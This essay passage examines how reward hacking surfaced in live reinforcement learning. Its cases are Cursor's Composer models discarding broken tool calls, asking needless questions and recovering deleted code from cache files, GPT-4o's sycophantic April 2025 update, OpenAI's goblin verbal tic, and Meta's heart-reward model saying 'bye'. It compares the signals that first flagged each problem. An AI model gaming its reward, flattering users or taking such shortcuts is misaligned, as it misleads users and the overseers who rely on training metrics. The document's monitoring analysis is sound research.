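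Discarding examples also distorts the log. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and the policy succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each:

| Behaviour on hard tasks | Mean logged reward | Variance of logged rewards | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 0.1 | 0.99 | 55% |
| Broken tool calls, discarded | 0.8 | 0.36 | 45% |

The mean rises and the variance falls, as they would if the policy had learned to solve 90% of all tasks. Counting the discarded examples would reveal the problem, because half of the data would be missing. Cursor doesn't explain how it discovered this hack. It fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and treating them as negative examples.

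In the second hack, Composer began asking unnecessary clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the incentive to ask never reversed because of a quirk in the reward. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor was monitoring this share, noticed it falling, and stabilised it by changing the reward function.

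Cursor's earlier work on code completion gives an example of an incentive that does reverse. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

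The policy therefore does better by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the length of the suggestion and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code. At the time, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that increase is relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), and most of the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

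Jackson and colleagues argue that live training carries a greater risk of reward hacking but also makes hacks harder to hide. In a simulation, a policy that cheats gets a higher score, but real users notice when their work doesn't get done, so each hack can alert developers to a problem. This is plausible for hacks that annoy people. Both of Composer's hacks exploited the software that converted behaviour into rewards, and neither gave users what they wanted. The argument is weaker when users like the behaviour that training should discourage.

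### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. Users liked this behaviour, at least in the short term.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combined several rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

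Before release, OpenAI's offline tests, which use stored prompts instead of live users, generally looked good, and users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that several candidate versions had reached the A/B stage. One, which staff called HH, stood out because, according to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day.

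Early on, OpenAI explained that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward based on them probably made the problem worse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier, shorter statement from OpenAI, attributes the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

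An invented example shows how a change in weights can tip the balance. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average:

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| One-sixth | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| One-third | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One-half | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Training favours honesty when the weight is below one-third and flattery when it is above. The rewards for the two answers differ by the same amount at a weight of one-sixth as at one-half. A group with equal numbers of each answer would therefore have the same reward variance at both weights, even though the updates would push the policy in opposite directions.

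Some expert testers were among the first to warn OpenAI, saying that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had reached the same view of HH, which was too eager to prolong conversations and praise users. Three employees described a Slack channel that the team had set up to discuss the sycophancy. In its milder account, OpenAI acknowledges earlier discussions of the risk but says that sycophancy wasn't an explicit part of the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Either way, the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave more weight to the favourable user data than to the testers' doubts.

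The release and withdrawal took less than a week:

| Date in April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| Friday 25 | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI begins restoring an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |

Users had complained almost immediately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention one who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and heard that the idea had potential.

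OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but according to the Times report, that version, released in late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The company kept the March version because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback removes only the changes made since the restored version, and a developer who compares each update only with the previous one can miss a problem that builds up over several updates.

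OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good, and to consider an additional trial with volunteers. The A/B test did not provide independent evidence because it measured users' approval, which was also part of the reward. A larger A/B test would have estimated approval more precisely without showing whether the model flattered users.

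### The goblin habit

The third case involved a harmless habit that is easier to count. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for ChatGPT's optional Nerdy personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language and enthusiasm for knowledge.

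After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI had no collapsed test score or spike in a training metric to link the increase to a particular change. It found the increase by investigating the model's verbal tics after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked for them to be included. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time. Staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, which led to a second investigation.

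The breakdown by personality gave the first useful clue. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. This means that goblins were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in all others. With invented totals, the calculation looks like this:

| Responses | Number of responses | Goblin mentions | Mentions per 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 25,000 | 200 | 80 |
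| All others | 975,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 300 | 3 |

A random sample of 1,000 responses would probably contain no goblins, while 1,000 Nerdy responses would contain about eight. If the Nerdy rate doubled and nothing else changed, the overall rate would rise only from 3 to 5 per 10,000. A developer has to calculate the rate separately for each type of use to see a change like this early.

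*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar breakdown, by model, language and subject. It also recommends a separate count of inappropriate uses, which requires someone to judge the context. For example, OpenAI's investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

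To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the rewards of reinforcement learning outputs with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" for the same task. The Nerdy reward scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Differences in task difficulty couldn't explain this, since each comparison was within one task. Within-prompt variance would show only that the outputs had different rewards, whereas this audit identified something that the higher-scoring outputs had in common.

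The audit worked because OpenAI already had a word to search for. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, try to find such habits without knowing them in advance. During training, a language model periodically reads rollouts and writes penalties for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to reward, and a judge applies them to every rollout. In tests on clinical counselling and creative writing, training without the penalties kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on external benchmarks. The rewarded habits spread to most responses and even to the trained model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't explicitly score. With the penalties, training could continue longer and gave better results.

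OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblin mentions without that prompt also rose during training, by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it. The timing is consistent with this, but the report doesn't describe a comparison run without the Nerdy reward, which would have been a more direct test.

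OpenAI describes a second route, through the training data. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards mentioned creatures, and the policy began to produce more answers like these. When developers use such answers for supervised fine-tuning, the next model learns the habit from the start. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when Nerdy was excluded from the GPT-5.4 figures.

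OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added a temporary instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids any mention of goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless clearly relevant to the request.

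Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting. In the invented example, moving all Nerdy users to the other settings would cut total mentions from 300 to about 103 without changing the weights. The fall therefore didn't show that OpenAI had removed the habit from the model.

*goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, provides some outside evidence for the habit, citing traffic from LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Its author tested GPT models for about an hour and couldn't produce the habit in exchanges of one question and one answer. That result is consistent with the habit being concentrated in particular uses, but an hour of testing can't establish that.

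### Which signal came first

In the cases where the companies report how they noticed a problem, the first warning came from people or from a count of a specific behaviour:

| Problem | First reported warning | Reported role of reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Composer's broken tool calls | Not reported | None |
| Composer's unnecessary questions | A fall in the share of responses with edits | None |
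| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Expert testers before release, then users' complaints | None |
| Goblins | Users' complaints about tone, and a researcher who had seen the words | None |

Cursor comes closest to discussing variance when it calls its live objective noisy, but it gives this as a reason for large batches, not as a sign of hacking. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers training in simulated coding sessions, mentions that the company doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, because doing so magnifies small differences. This training decision doesn't involve using variance as a warning sign.

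According to the same report, Cursor watched for unexpected behaviour during training. Composer 2 began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times the only tool it used was the terminal. Cursor added rewards to correct such habits when they appeared. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a later Cursor announcement, describes training tasks that included restoring features deleted from a codebase. The model recovered one deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another task it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found these workarounds with monitoring tools that use AI agents.

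A study from Meta also found a hack by examining behaviour. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would respond to a message with a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real reaction rate. They then trained a Llama model on a combination of this reward and rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested different weights on at least a million live prompts each:

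| Weight on the heart reward | Change in heart reactions | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues read the model's responses and found that, with the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye in every message, even when the user hadn't ended the conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, probably because users often give hearts at the end of a conversation. If that ratio still held, the extra goodbyes would have raised the heart rate by only about 2%, so they can't explain most of the 28% increase. The more cheerful tone is a more likely cause, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

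The variance of the live reactions would have given no separate warning. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so the variance is almost equal to the mean, and both rose by 28%. rlwatch warns only if the variance triples. Rewards this rare also make the gains hard to measure. The 95% interval for the smaller increase runs from about 1% to 19%, and it assumes the prompts are independent.

No company reports that reward variance played a role, but it may have. Companies may have looked at it and found nothing worth publishing, or they may not have looked. All three main accounts come from the companies whose models misbehaved, and those companies choose which problems to disclose. The GPT-4o case has the best outside check, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed employees, some of whom spoke without the company's approval. For Composer's hacks, Cursor's own posts are the only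 evidence.

The testers' doubts about GPT-4o stand out in hindsight because the release went badly. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have felt uneasy about versions that later caused no trouble, so we can't tell from this case how many harmless releases a developer would block if it stopped every one that felt slightly off.
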